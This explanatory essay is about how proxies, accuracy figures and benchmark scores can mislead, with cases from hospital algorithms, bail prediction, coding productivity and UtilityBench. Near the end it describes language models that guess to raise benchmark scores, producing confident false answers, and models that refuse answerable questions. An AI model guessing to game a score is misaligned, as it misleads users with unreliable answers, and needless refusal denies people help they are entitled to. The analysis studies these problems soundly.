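Accurate predictions do not improve a bad aim. Passi and Barocas mention US colleges that predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enroll. A college can take a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student, split it among four richer ones who will pay the rest of their tuition, and gain an extra $240,000 over four years. Even when the aim is good, the decision based on a prediction may do little to serve it. Putting patients' urgent messages first helps only if a nurse is on duty to read them,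 and a patient who writes on Saturday night may instead need an automatic instruction to call an ambulance.

The choice of target variable affects who benefits. If CarCorp had matched leads to dealers using the dealers' past decisions, almost everyone would have had a chance with some dealer, but the system would have repeated any prejudice in those decisions. The 500 threshold might have led dealers to consider people they usually turned away, but it excluded everyone with a lower score. Passi and Barocas think neither choice is clearly fairer. The team never debated which was fairer and chose the target its data allowed.

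Labels often record what somebody did, which can differ from what they would have done on reflection. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system that predicts clicks when its makers hope to learn what people prefer. Similarly, a system that imitates radiologists learns the diagnoses they made in the moment. A test cannot reveal the problem if its labels come from the same source as the training labels. Passi and Barocas make this point about arrests, a common stand-in for crime in police software. A system can learn the bias in arrest records and then score well for reproducing it.

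### Medical spending in place of medical need

The hospital program in the table is real, and its label had large consequences. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used commercial system that helps US hospitals and insurers choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile for its program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could enroll them.

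Nobody can look up which patients would gain most from such a program, because that requires knowing how each patient would do with and without it. Hospitals assume the sickest patients gain most. The developer measured sickness by the next year's medical spending, which insurers record for everyone.

By that measure the system treated both groups alike. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' health, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

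Costs were similar at the same score because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distance, distrust of doctors and discrimination. The system did not use race as an input, but a system that predicts spending accurately will still reproduce the gap in spending.

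To see how this affected admission to the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

An ordinary benchmark would not have caught the problem. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used systems of this type, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. More patients or cleaner claims data would have made that comparison more precise, but it still would not have tested how well the systems predicted health.

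Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
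| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models perform reasonably well on all three outcomes. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a simple validity check for a target variable, which is to see whether it predicts related outcomes. Total cost passes this check, since the 3 per cent of patients ranked highest by the model trained on it have 10.5 per cent of all chronic conditions. But changing the label almost doubles the share of Black patients in that group, so the check has to compare groups of patients as well as averages.

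Such a check need not take much data. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a method called AEquity can identify the least biased of these labels from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the data. But AEquity can only choose among recorded outcomes.

The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so if Black patients see specialists less often, the real gap may be larger than the measured one. Cost was also a defensible choice, since the program was partly meant to save money. But the finding has support beyond one hospital, because the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted cost with predicted health reduced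 this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors could have corrected the scores but did so only slightly. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band, 26.9 per cent.

### Outcomes that the label leaves out

A label can be accurate and matter to the decision-maker but still cover only part of what is at stake. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when comparing a prediction model with judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The model predicts what a defendant would do if released. A judge may care about more than that, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. If she releases a slightly riskier defendant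 for such a reason, a comparison on the label alone counts her decision as a mistake.

Economists call the missing outcomes omitted payoffs. The value of a decision is a weighted sum,

value = w₁ × (outcome in the label) + w₂ × (outcome left out) + …

and a test on the label measures only the first term. A system can beat people on that term and do worse overall. In the clinic, software that always puts refill requests last loses no points if their label is "routine", even if some patients run out of tablets while they wait.

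Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the model's advantage would disappear when other outcomes were considered. In their simulations, releasing and jailing people according to the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. So considering outcomes the model was not built to predict does not necessarily favour the judge. But the researchers could check only outcomes that appear in the data, and a judge's other reasons may not appear there.

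Their data had another gap that affects many labels. Nobody could observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, since lenient judges release some people whom stricter ones would have jailed. The clinic has a similar problem. If a nurse calls back within minutes and the patient recovers, the record does not show whether the message was urgent.

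For a public agency, some of the omitted payoffs are legal duties. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws criteria for benchmarks from research on public administration. A suitable benchmark would have realistic public-sector tasks, link them into a whole process, and report cost and fairness as well as success. The researchers used a language model, validated by experts, to check 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. None met all the criteria, partly because the criteria describe an ideal and deliberately ignore whether anyone could build it. It is more useful to know that the benchmarks fell short mostly in their relevance to the public sector and in what they measured besides performance.

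### More code

Software companies can easily count their output, so programming is a good place to see how much a proxy can change without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. Programmers usually submit work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

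In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues, including Koyejo, analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months whose AI use did not change. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. This assumes that without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as the others. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI put the average effect at about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. The direction of the effect is therefore better established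 than its size. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so they regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

They also checked whether developers had padded the count. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have made pull requests shorter, but the median length rose from 35 to 61 lines. Requests that added features increased about as much as the total or more, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The developers seem to have produced more real code, but He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

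To find that out, somebody would have to follow the code further, to the releases that reach customers and how customers use them. Suppose coding activity at another company doubled, releases rose by 25 per cent and downloads stayed the same. Each release would then involve 1.6 times as much coding activity as before.

Comparing several stages in this way can show where a gain shrinks, which a count of pull requests cannot. A smaller gain at a later stage would not prove that the extra work was worthless. A release that repairs a fault helps existing users without attracting new ones, and downloads may take time to rise. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, since people download programs they never open. The study by He and colleagues gives evidence about what AI did to one company's output, but it does not measure what customers gained. A manager would need that measure to certify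 that an AI tool makes the company more productive.

### How a good proxy stops being one

A proxy that once served its purpose can stop serving it when the cases change. CarCorp's threshold of 500 came from past lending. If interest rates rose and dealers began to require 550, a model could still predict perfectly who scored above 500 while its leads became worse, and the company might not notice for some time. Passi and Barocas observe that the rule could also shape what dealers do, since dealers who received only people with scores above 500 would finance only such people. The dealers' records would then appear to confirm the rule.

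People also change how they work, which can change what a measure means even if nobody games it as Goodhart's law would predict. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. A merged pull request had usually meant that a colleague had looked at the code. By 2026 it meant this less often, but the count of merged pull requests did not reflect the change.

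The code may be no worse, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise and AI-written code did not lead to more quick repairs. But both measures cover only the short term and can miss defects that come to light months later.

Sometimes an organisation's aim changes, or its leaders realise they described it badly. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, cut the time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to less than 2, and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. The company kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could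 always reach a human.

In 2024 Klarna also reported on quality, saying that customers were as satisfied with its AI assistant as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent. Averages like these can hide poor results for a small group of customers with difficult problems, for whom a quick answer is no use. But Klarna's statements do not show whether that happened or whether the company came to want more from its customer service.

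### Testing a proxy against the outcome

Medical researchers have long experience with proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients who had certain extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they believed this would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Doctors first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. If it did, the patient entered the main trial and was randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already succeeded in these patients, as judged by the surrogate. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had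 died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

The extra beats did predict death. But a drug can affect the heart in more than one way, and these drugs apparently caused fatal rhythms in some patients, which a count of extra beats did not reveal. A correlation between proxy and outcome, however strong, is therefore not enough, because it was observed in patients before anyone tried to change the proxy.

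The statistician Ross Prentice (1989) set out stricter conditions in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the last condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient had should not change the predicted outcome. The surrogate in CAST failed this condition, since the drugs improved it but made the outcome worse. Obermeyer and colleagues applied a test of the same form, with race in place of treatment and health in place of the outcome. Once they knew a patient's score, race should have given them no further information about the patient's health, but it did.

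A single trial can show that a surrogate is bad, but it can rarely establish that one is good, so researchers prefer to look across many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Blood pressure is accepted as a surrogate largely because several kinds of drug that lower it also prevent strokes. Accuracy in sorting messages could become accepted in the same way if clinics that switched to more accurate software repeatedly found that fewer patients were harmed by waiting. Even then, a product that worked in a new way would need its own check, as a new type of drug does.

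### When a proxy is good enough

A hospital administrator could fairly answer that she has to use some proxy, because health has no single measure and a program's benefits may take years to appear. Passi and Barocas agree that every translation of a goal into a solvable problem is imperfect, and they do not blame CarCorp's staff for failing to find a perfect one.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how an AI system changes what people can do over time. They describe 28 cases, from fields such as education, health care and software, in which success on a benchmark or similar measure did not bring the expected benefit. The cases show that proxies fail in many fields, but they do not show how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose them to illustrate the problem. Their alternative also relies on proxies, such as how much a student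 remembers later. These are closer to the organisation's purpose than a benchmark score, but they take longer to produce a result.

The administrator's answer is good enough when the people who rely on the proxy would soon notice if it failed and could stop using it. CarCorp's dealers could do both, because a dealer who cannot finance the people on his list loses sales and stops paying for the list. The answer is also good enough when somebody has recently compared the proxy with the outcome, for each group of people it affects, and found that the two agree closely.

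Neither was true of the hospital program. A patient whom the system passed over had no obvious way to know that a score had played a part, and spending had looked like a good measure of need for years. A certificate could accurately have said that the system predicts medical spending, but certifying that it identifies the patients with the greatest need would have required comparing its scores with patients' health, even though need is hard to measure.

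The clinic could make a rough comparison with little effort. It could run the software on last year's messages and count how many patients whose messages were marked routine went to an emergency department within a week. It should count separately for older patients and for those writing in a second language. The count could be too high or too low, because some patients will have gone for unrelated reasons and a nurse's quick reply will have prevented other visits. But it would measure what happened to patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found their gap in much the same way, by comparing the scores with health records that the hospital already had.

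## What does an accuracy figure say about the cost of errors?

Suppose the clinic has checked its labels against patients' later outcomes and found that they agree well. An accuracy figure based on those labels then reflects real mistakes, but the clinic still needs to assign a cost to each kind of mistake before it can calculate the expected cost.

### The cost matrix and the rule for acting

A cost matrix gives a price for every combination of what the software does and what is true. This one uses invented figures for the clinic, with c_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative) and c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive):

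| | Message is urgent | Message is routine |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks it urgent | 0 | c_FP = 10 |
| Software marks it routine | c_FN = 1,000 | 0 |

The unit could be dollars or minutes of a nurse's time. Realistic figures are hard to find, but the arithmetic is the same whatever they are. Each entry is the extra cost compared with the right decision about the same message, so a correct decision is entered as zero even when it takes a nurse's time, as it does for an urgent message.

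Now take a message that has probability p of being urgent. If the software marks it urgent, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If the software marks it routine, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, set the two equal to find the point at which the better decision changes. Marking the message urgent is at least as cheap when

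p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

For the clinic this threshold is 10 / 1,010, or about 1 per cent, so the software should mark a message urgent even when it is 98 per cent likely to be routine. Many of its flags will then be false alarms, but the clinic should prefer this because a hundred false alarms are no worse than one miss.

If both errors cost the same, the threshold is one half, and the software should choose the likelier label. The expected cost per message is that common cost times the error rate, so the most accurate system also has the lowest expected cost. This is the only case in which accuracy is sure to rank systems by cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that a court choosing a prediction tool for its accuracy would be treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which most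 legal systems do not.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose the clinic tests two systems on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent. System A misses 5 urgent messages and raises 45 false alarms. System B misses 40 urgent messages and raises 10 false alarms. Each makes 50 mistakes, so both are 95 per cent accurate. But if each missed urgent message costs 1,000 and each false alarm costs 10, A's mistakes cost 5,450 in total and B's cost 40,100.

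The clinic could also use no software and have nurses treat every message as urgent. This policy would be 10 per cent accurate, but its 900 false alarms would cost 9,000, less than a quarter of what B costs.

The mix of messages may change next winter. Suppose only 10 in 1,000 are urgent and each system keeps its error rates. A still gets 5 per cent of each kind wrong, while B misses 40 per cent of urgent messages and raises an alarm for 1.1 per cent of routine ones. The table gives the expected results for both mixes.

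| | Accuracy, 100 urgent | Cost, 100 urgent | Accuracy, 10 urgent | Cost, 10 urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 5,450 | 95% | 995 |
| System B | 95% | 40,100 | 98.5% | 4,110 |
| Mark everything urgent | 10% | 9,000 | 1% | 9,900 |
| Mark everything routine | 90% | 100,000 | 99% | 10,000 |

B is now clearly more accurate than A but still costs about four times as much. Marking every message routine is the most accurate policy, but it finds no urgent messages and costs the most. B does well on routine messages, and there are now more of them, so its accuracy rose without it getting any better at its task. For this reason, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracy across groups with different base rates is generally not meaningful.

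An accuracy of 95 per cent means 50 mistakes on the original 1,000 messages. These could cost from 500, if all were false alarms, to 50,000, if all were misses. A vendor can remove this uncertainty, without further testing, by publishing the number of false alarms and the number of misses. Each clinic can then calculate the total using its own cost for each type of error.

A clinic often doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 100 urgent messages, A makes 35 fewer misses than B and 35 more false alarms, so A is better whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. With 10 urgent messages, A is better whenever a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic that can't decide whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as bad can still choose A, because it is better in both cases.

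It would have more trouble deciding whether to use A at all. With 100 urgent messages, A is better than treating every message as urgent only if a miss is less than 171 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the harm from A's five misses outweighs the time it saves.

The calculation also assumes that each false alarm costs the same however many there are. Flores, Schiff and their co-authors distinguish decisions an organisation can make case by case from those in which cases compete for a fixed number of places. If nurses can open only 50 messages in the first hour, marking everything urgent puts patients back in a queue, so the figure of 9,000 for that policy is too low. The clinic would then want to know how many of the software's 50 highest-ranked messages are urgent.

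### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way of comparing medical prediction models in 2006 that shows the result for many cost ratios at once. It begins with net benefit. For n messages and a threshold t,

net benefit = (urgent messages found) / n − (false alarms) / n × t / (1 − t)

When t is the threshold from the cost matrix, t / (1 − t) equals c_FP / c_FN, so the formula weighs false alarms against urgent messages found using the ratio the clinic has chosen. At a threshold of 1 per cent, about 100 false alarms cancel out one urgent message found.

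The next table applies the formula to the test with 100 urgent messages. Marking every message routine always scores zero, because it finds no urgent messages and raises no false alarms.

| Cost of a miss to cost of a false alarm | Threshold | System A | System B | Mark everything urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 94.6 | 59.9 | 91.0 |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 90.0 | 58.9 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | −800 |
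| 1 to 4 | 80% | −85.0 | 20.0 | −3,500 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 messages.*

When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, using A is worth as much as finding 94.6 of the 100 urgent messages with no false alarms. A and B tie in the row where the two errors are equally bad, which is the weighting used in accuracy. B is better only when a false alarm is worse than a miss.

A decision curve plots these values for every threshold, alongside those of the two policies that need no software. A doctor can check whether one model is best across the range of thresholds that seems reasonable. A and B give only a label, so their counts are the same in every row. Software that gives a probability flags fewer messages as the threshold rises, so its counts change along the curve.

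If the curves of two models cross within the reasonable range of thresholds, the plot alone does not show which model is better. Somebody then has to decide how much weight to give each threshold.

### The Brier score as an average over cost ratios

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, already includes one such weighting. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a message is urgent and the outcome, which is 1 for urgent and 0 for routine, so lower scores are better. If the software gives an urgent message a probability of 0.7, that message contributes (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

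Squared error is easiest to link to costs when the two costs add up to 1, so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The threshold is then also c. Suppose the software gives a message probability s of being urgent. If the message is urgent, a clinic that follows the rule misses it whenever c is above s, at a cost of 1 − c. Averaged over all values of c between 0 and 1, this cost is (1 − s)² / 2. If the message is routine, the clinic raises a false alarm whenever c is at or below s, and the average cost is s² / 2. Each average is half of the message's squared error.

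Half the Brier score is therefore the average cost of using the software when every value of c is equally likely. Statisticians have known this since the 1960s. Flores and colleagues state the result in terms of regret, the extra cost compared with perfect prediction. They leave out the factor of one half, which does not change any ranking.

This average is a poor match for the clinic. Half of its weight goes to cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and one fiftieth goes to thresholds below 2 per cent, which include the clinic's. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. Logarithmic loss, another common score for probabilities, puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 100 per cent, but it also covers the full range.

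Flores and colleagues answer the objection by averaging over a limited range of thresholds. If the clinic thinks a miss is as bad as 50 to 200 false alarms, its threshold lies between about 0.5 and 2 per cent. The bounded Brier score raises any stated probability below 0.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, lowers any above 2 per cent to 2 per cent, and calculates the usual squared errors. It then subtracts the errors that perfect predictions would still have after the same adjustment, and divides by the width of the range. The difference between 30 and 60 per cent no longer affects the score, because the clinic would flag both messages.

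Changing the range of thresholds can change which model scores best. Doctors may prescribe the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a woman's risk is high enough, but they disagree about the threshold, with proposals between 1.66 and 3 per cent. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict this risk. The one they had tuned for decisions near 2 per cent had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the best bounded score for the disputed range, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. A hospital that chose by the ordinary score would have rejected the model that made the best decisions at the thresholds doctors use.

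That comparison covers a single dataset. The bounded score also assumes that every cost ratio in the range should count equally and that the cost of a miss is the same at each ratio. A clinic that is fairly sure of its ratio loses little by using net benefit at that ratio instead.

### What researchers report

Few researchers use any of these measures. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (machine learning), FAccT (its social effects) and CHIL (health), and record how they evaluated systems that make yes-or-no decisions. At ICML and FAccT, more than half of the relevant papers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15 per cent reported scores for probabilities, such as the Brier score and logarithmic loss. These shares are approximate because a language model did the counting, but the gap is too wide for a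 fair number of errors to close it.

The health researchers preferred a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen routine one. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on a particular threshold, but it measures only how well the software ranks the messages. Dividing every correct probability by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a clinic that relied on the resulting probabilities would miss many more urgent messages.

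AUC also contains an implicit assumption about the relative costs of false positives and false negatives. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUC averages performance over different ratios of these costs, and the model's own scores determine how much weight each ratio gets. Two models compared by AUC are therefore assessed with different weights. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC mainly where an organisation can act on a limited number of cases and does not yet know how many.

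### What calibration adds

Clinics that weigh errors differently can use the same system if its probabilities are well calibrated. If a small clinic thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and a large one thinks it is as bad as 100, the first can set a threshold of 4.8 per cent and the second a threshold of 1 per cent, without retraining the software. Software that gives only a label has the vendor's weighting of the two errors built in, whether or not the vendor thought about it.

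A calibrated system can still be useless. In a clinic where 10 per cent of messages are urgent, software that gives every message a 10 per cent probability of being urgent is perfectly calibrated but can't sort them. Flores, Smith and their co-authors observe that a model can also support the best decisions without being calibrated everywhere, as long as it correctly places each case above or below the threshold. If the software gives 40 per cent to messages that are urgent 70 per cent of the time, a clinic with a threshold of 1 per cent makes the same decisions as it would with the correct figure.

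A change in the base rate disturbs calibration in a predictable way. Developers often train and test medical models on sets with far more positive cases than a hospital sees. Suppose half of the vendor's training messages were urgent, and the software gives a new message a 5 per cent probability of being urgent. In a clinic where one message in ten is urgent, Bayes' rule lowers the odds by a factor of nine, and the probability becomes about 0.6 per cent. This correction moves the message from above the clinic's threshold to below it. The correction works only if urgent messages look the same in both places and are just rarer in the clinic. The calculation for systems A and B relied on the same assumption in keeping their error rates fixed.

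Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, measured the harm done by poor calibration. They tested a recent type of model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text, so that other software can act on the numbers directly. In one task, the model assigned customer-support tickets to one of five priority levels. The penalty was 2 points for each level a ticket was set too low and 1 point for each level too high. The most accurate model, a commercial product called Jev, received 1,080 penalty points per 10,000 tickets when the researchers took its most likely answer each time. The total rose to 2,300 when they used its probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty.

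The rule for acting would have lowered the cost of errors if the probabilities had been right. But Jev was underconfident and gave higher levels too much probability, so the rule moved many correctly placed tickets to a higher level. Underconfidence did more damage with phishing emails, where a missed attack counted as much as 20 false alarms, so the rule flagged any email with more than a 4.8 per cent probability of being an attack. Jev gave almost every legitimate email a probability above that threshold, and the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails. The rule often helped weaker models. One model's cost on the tickets fell from 8,980 points to 5,000 because its likeliest answers were poor to begin with.

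Sharma and colleagues generated their tickets from only 15 templates, so the exact figures may not hold for real customers. But the mechanism does not depend on the templates. When one error costs far more than the other, the threshold lies close to 0 or 1, and a small mistake in the probability can change many decisions.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, also found the opposite danger. They used similar models to decide which requests to let through and which documents to discard, and set a limit on the share of harmful requests among those let through or of valuable documents among those discarded. In the clinic, this would be a limit on the share of urgent messages in the routine pile. If a model is calibrated, setting its threshold equal to the limit is guaranteed to keep the share within the limit. In 42 per cent of 250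 combinations of model, dataset and limit, the observed share exceeded the limit, by as much as 73 percentage points. Jev's average calibration error was 0.03 on one dataset and 0.29 on another, so a vendor cannot certify calibration once for all uses.

Messoudi and Mansar also chose thresholds with a statistical test on separate labelled data. These thresholds exceeded the limit in 7.8 per cent of cases, but the test found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 combinations. The limits ranged from 5 to 50 per cent, and at 5 per cent the test found an acceptable threshold for only 10 of 47 pairs of model and dataset. Limits as strict as the clinic's would need many more labelled cases.

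Even a model that states a good probability may not act on it. Yamin and colleagues gave six small language models 200 cases, such as a student who might drop out, and stated the cost of each kind of error. The models had to report a probability and choose whether to act. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced that share to between 5 and 8 per cent for three of the models. The probabilities also shifted when the researchers added the costs, even though the evidence stayed the same.

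In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues sometimes left out one or both of the costs. The rule then gives no threshold, so the right response is to name what is missing and make no decision. When they answered directly, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Yamin and colleagues chose small models because many organisations need software that runs on their own machines, and they cite evidence that the largest models are more consistent. But a test that scores only probabilities, or only final answers, would not reveal the problem in small or large models.

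### Why scoring only correct answers rewards guessing

A language model can decline to answer a question. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options each. If it declines the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it will get about 10 of them right and score about 70, but its users will receive about 30 wrong answers that look just like the correct ones. According to Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, Kalai and colleagues showed in *Nature* the same year that evaluating models by accuracy encourages guessing and therefore hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. A developer who selects models by their benchmark scores will tend to select ones that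 guess.

Taking points off for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns nothing, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p) × L points, where p is the chance of being right. This is positive only when p is above L / (1 + L). With a 1-point penalty, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a 9-point penalty, when it is more than 90 per cent sure. In the example, guessing at the 40 questions would lower the score from 60 to 40 with a 1-point penalty.

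Scoring with the same penalty for every wrong answer still counts all errors as equally harmful. A wrong answer to a practice algebra problem wastes a few minutes, but a wrong dose of medicine can injure someone.

### UtilityBench

Lei and colleagues built a benchmark of 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty L for a wrong answer. Half come from 17 existing datasets on subjects such as medicine, law and programming, and have answers that the researchers can check. The other half come from the AbstentionBench collection and call for refusal, because they lack necessary information or contain a false premise. A correct answer earns 1 point, and so does refusing a question that calls for it. Refusing an answerable question loses points, because the user must then seek help elsewhere. Lei and colleagues set this penalty, C_R, at 2 for every answerable question.

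Lei and colleagues set the penalties by showing language models four questions at a time and asking where a wrong answer would do the most harm and where it would do the least. With this method, called best-worst scaling, the language models don't have to put a number on any single harm. A statistical model combined the choices from 18,750 such groups into one scale. The researchers fixed the middle question at a penalty of 2, and the others range from 0.07 to 105.

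For a question that the model knows to be answerable, the best policy follows from comparing p − (1 − p) × L with −C_R. Answering is at least as good when

p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

This is the clinic's rule in another form. A wrong answer is worth L − C_R less than refusing, and a correct answer is worth 1 + C_R more. These differences replace c_FP and c_FN, and they add up to 1 + L.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. To calculate their main score, UtilityAUC, they kept a model's most confident responses, replaced the rest with refusals, and averaged the points over every possible cut-off. The score runs from 0 for the worst possible result on these questions to 1 for the best. In the main comparison, they measured confidence only by whether the model had answered at all.

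OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered more of the answerable questions than any other model tested, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC. The counts below are based on the published percentages and are rounded to the nearest ten.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 5,620 | 4,630 |
| Answerable, wrong | 1,680 | 1,170 |
| Answerable, refused | 200 | 1,700 |
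| Calls for refusal, refused | 4,680 | 6,890 |
| Calls for refusal, answered | 2,820 | 610 |
| UtilityAUC | 0.730 | 0.823 |

One question described a 51-year-old woman whose hands tremble and asked which of four drugs was best, without giving a diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol and lost 14.6 points for answering, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to answer. But Gemini also refused to say when a piece of evidence counts as hearsay, a standard legal question that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly. Across the answerable subjects, GPT-5.6 Sol had the advantage where the penalty for mistakes was small and lost more where it was large.

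More reasoning did not reliably help. When Lei and colleagues switched on reasoning for the model MiMo V2.5, correct answers rose from 60 to 74 per cent of the answerable questions, but correct refusals fell from 82 to 58 per cent and UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691. An ordinary benchmark of answerable questions would have shown only the improvement.

### How far the UtilityBench result depends on its settings

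Gemini's lead is due in large part to the mix of questions. Half of the set calls for refusal, and Gemini handled about 2,200 more of those questions correctly. It would therefore lead even on a count of correct answers and correct refusals without penalties. That count has the same top six models as UtilityAUC, in a different order. The penalties matter more lower in the ranking, where they move Claude Haiku 4.5 from 13th place to 19th.

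Half the questions in UtilityBench call for refusal, but users may ask far fewer of these. If every wrong answer carried the average penalty of 5.1 points, GPT-5.6 Sol would outscore Gemini on the answerable half, and it would lead overall if fewer than about one question in ten called for refusal. This estimate is rough because the extra questions that GPT-5.6 Sol gets wrong may carry larger penalties than average. At about 8 points each, its lead on the answerable half would disappear. Still, a company whose customers rarely ask unanswerable questions could not conclude from UtilityBench that Gemini is the better choice.

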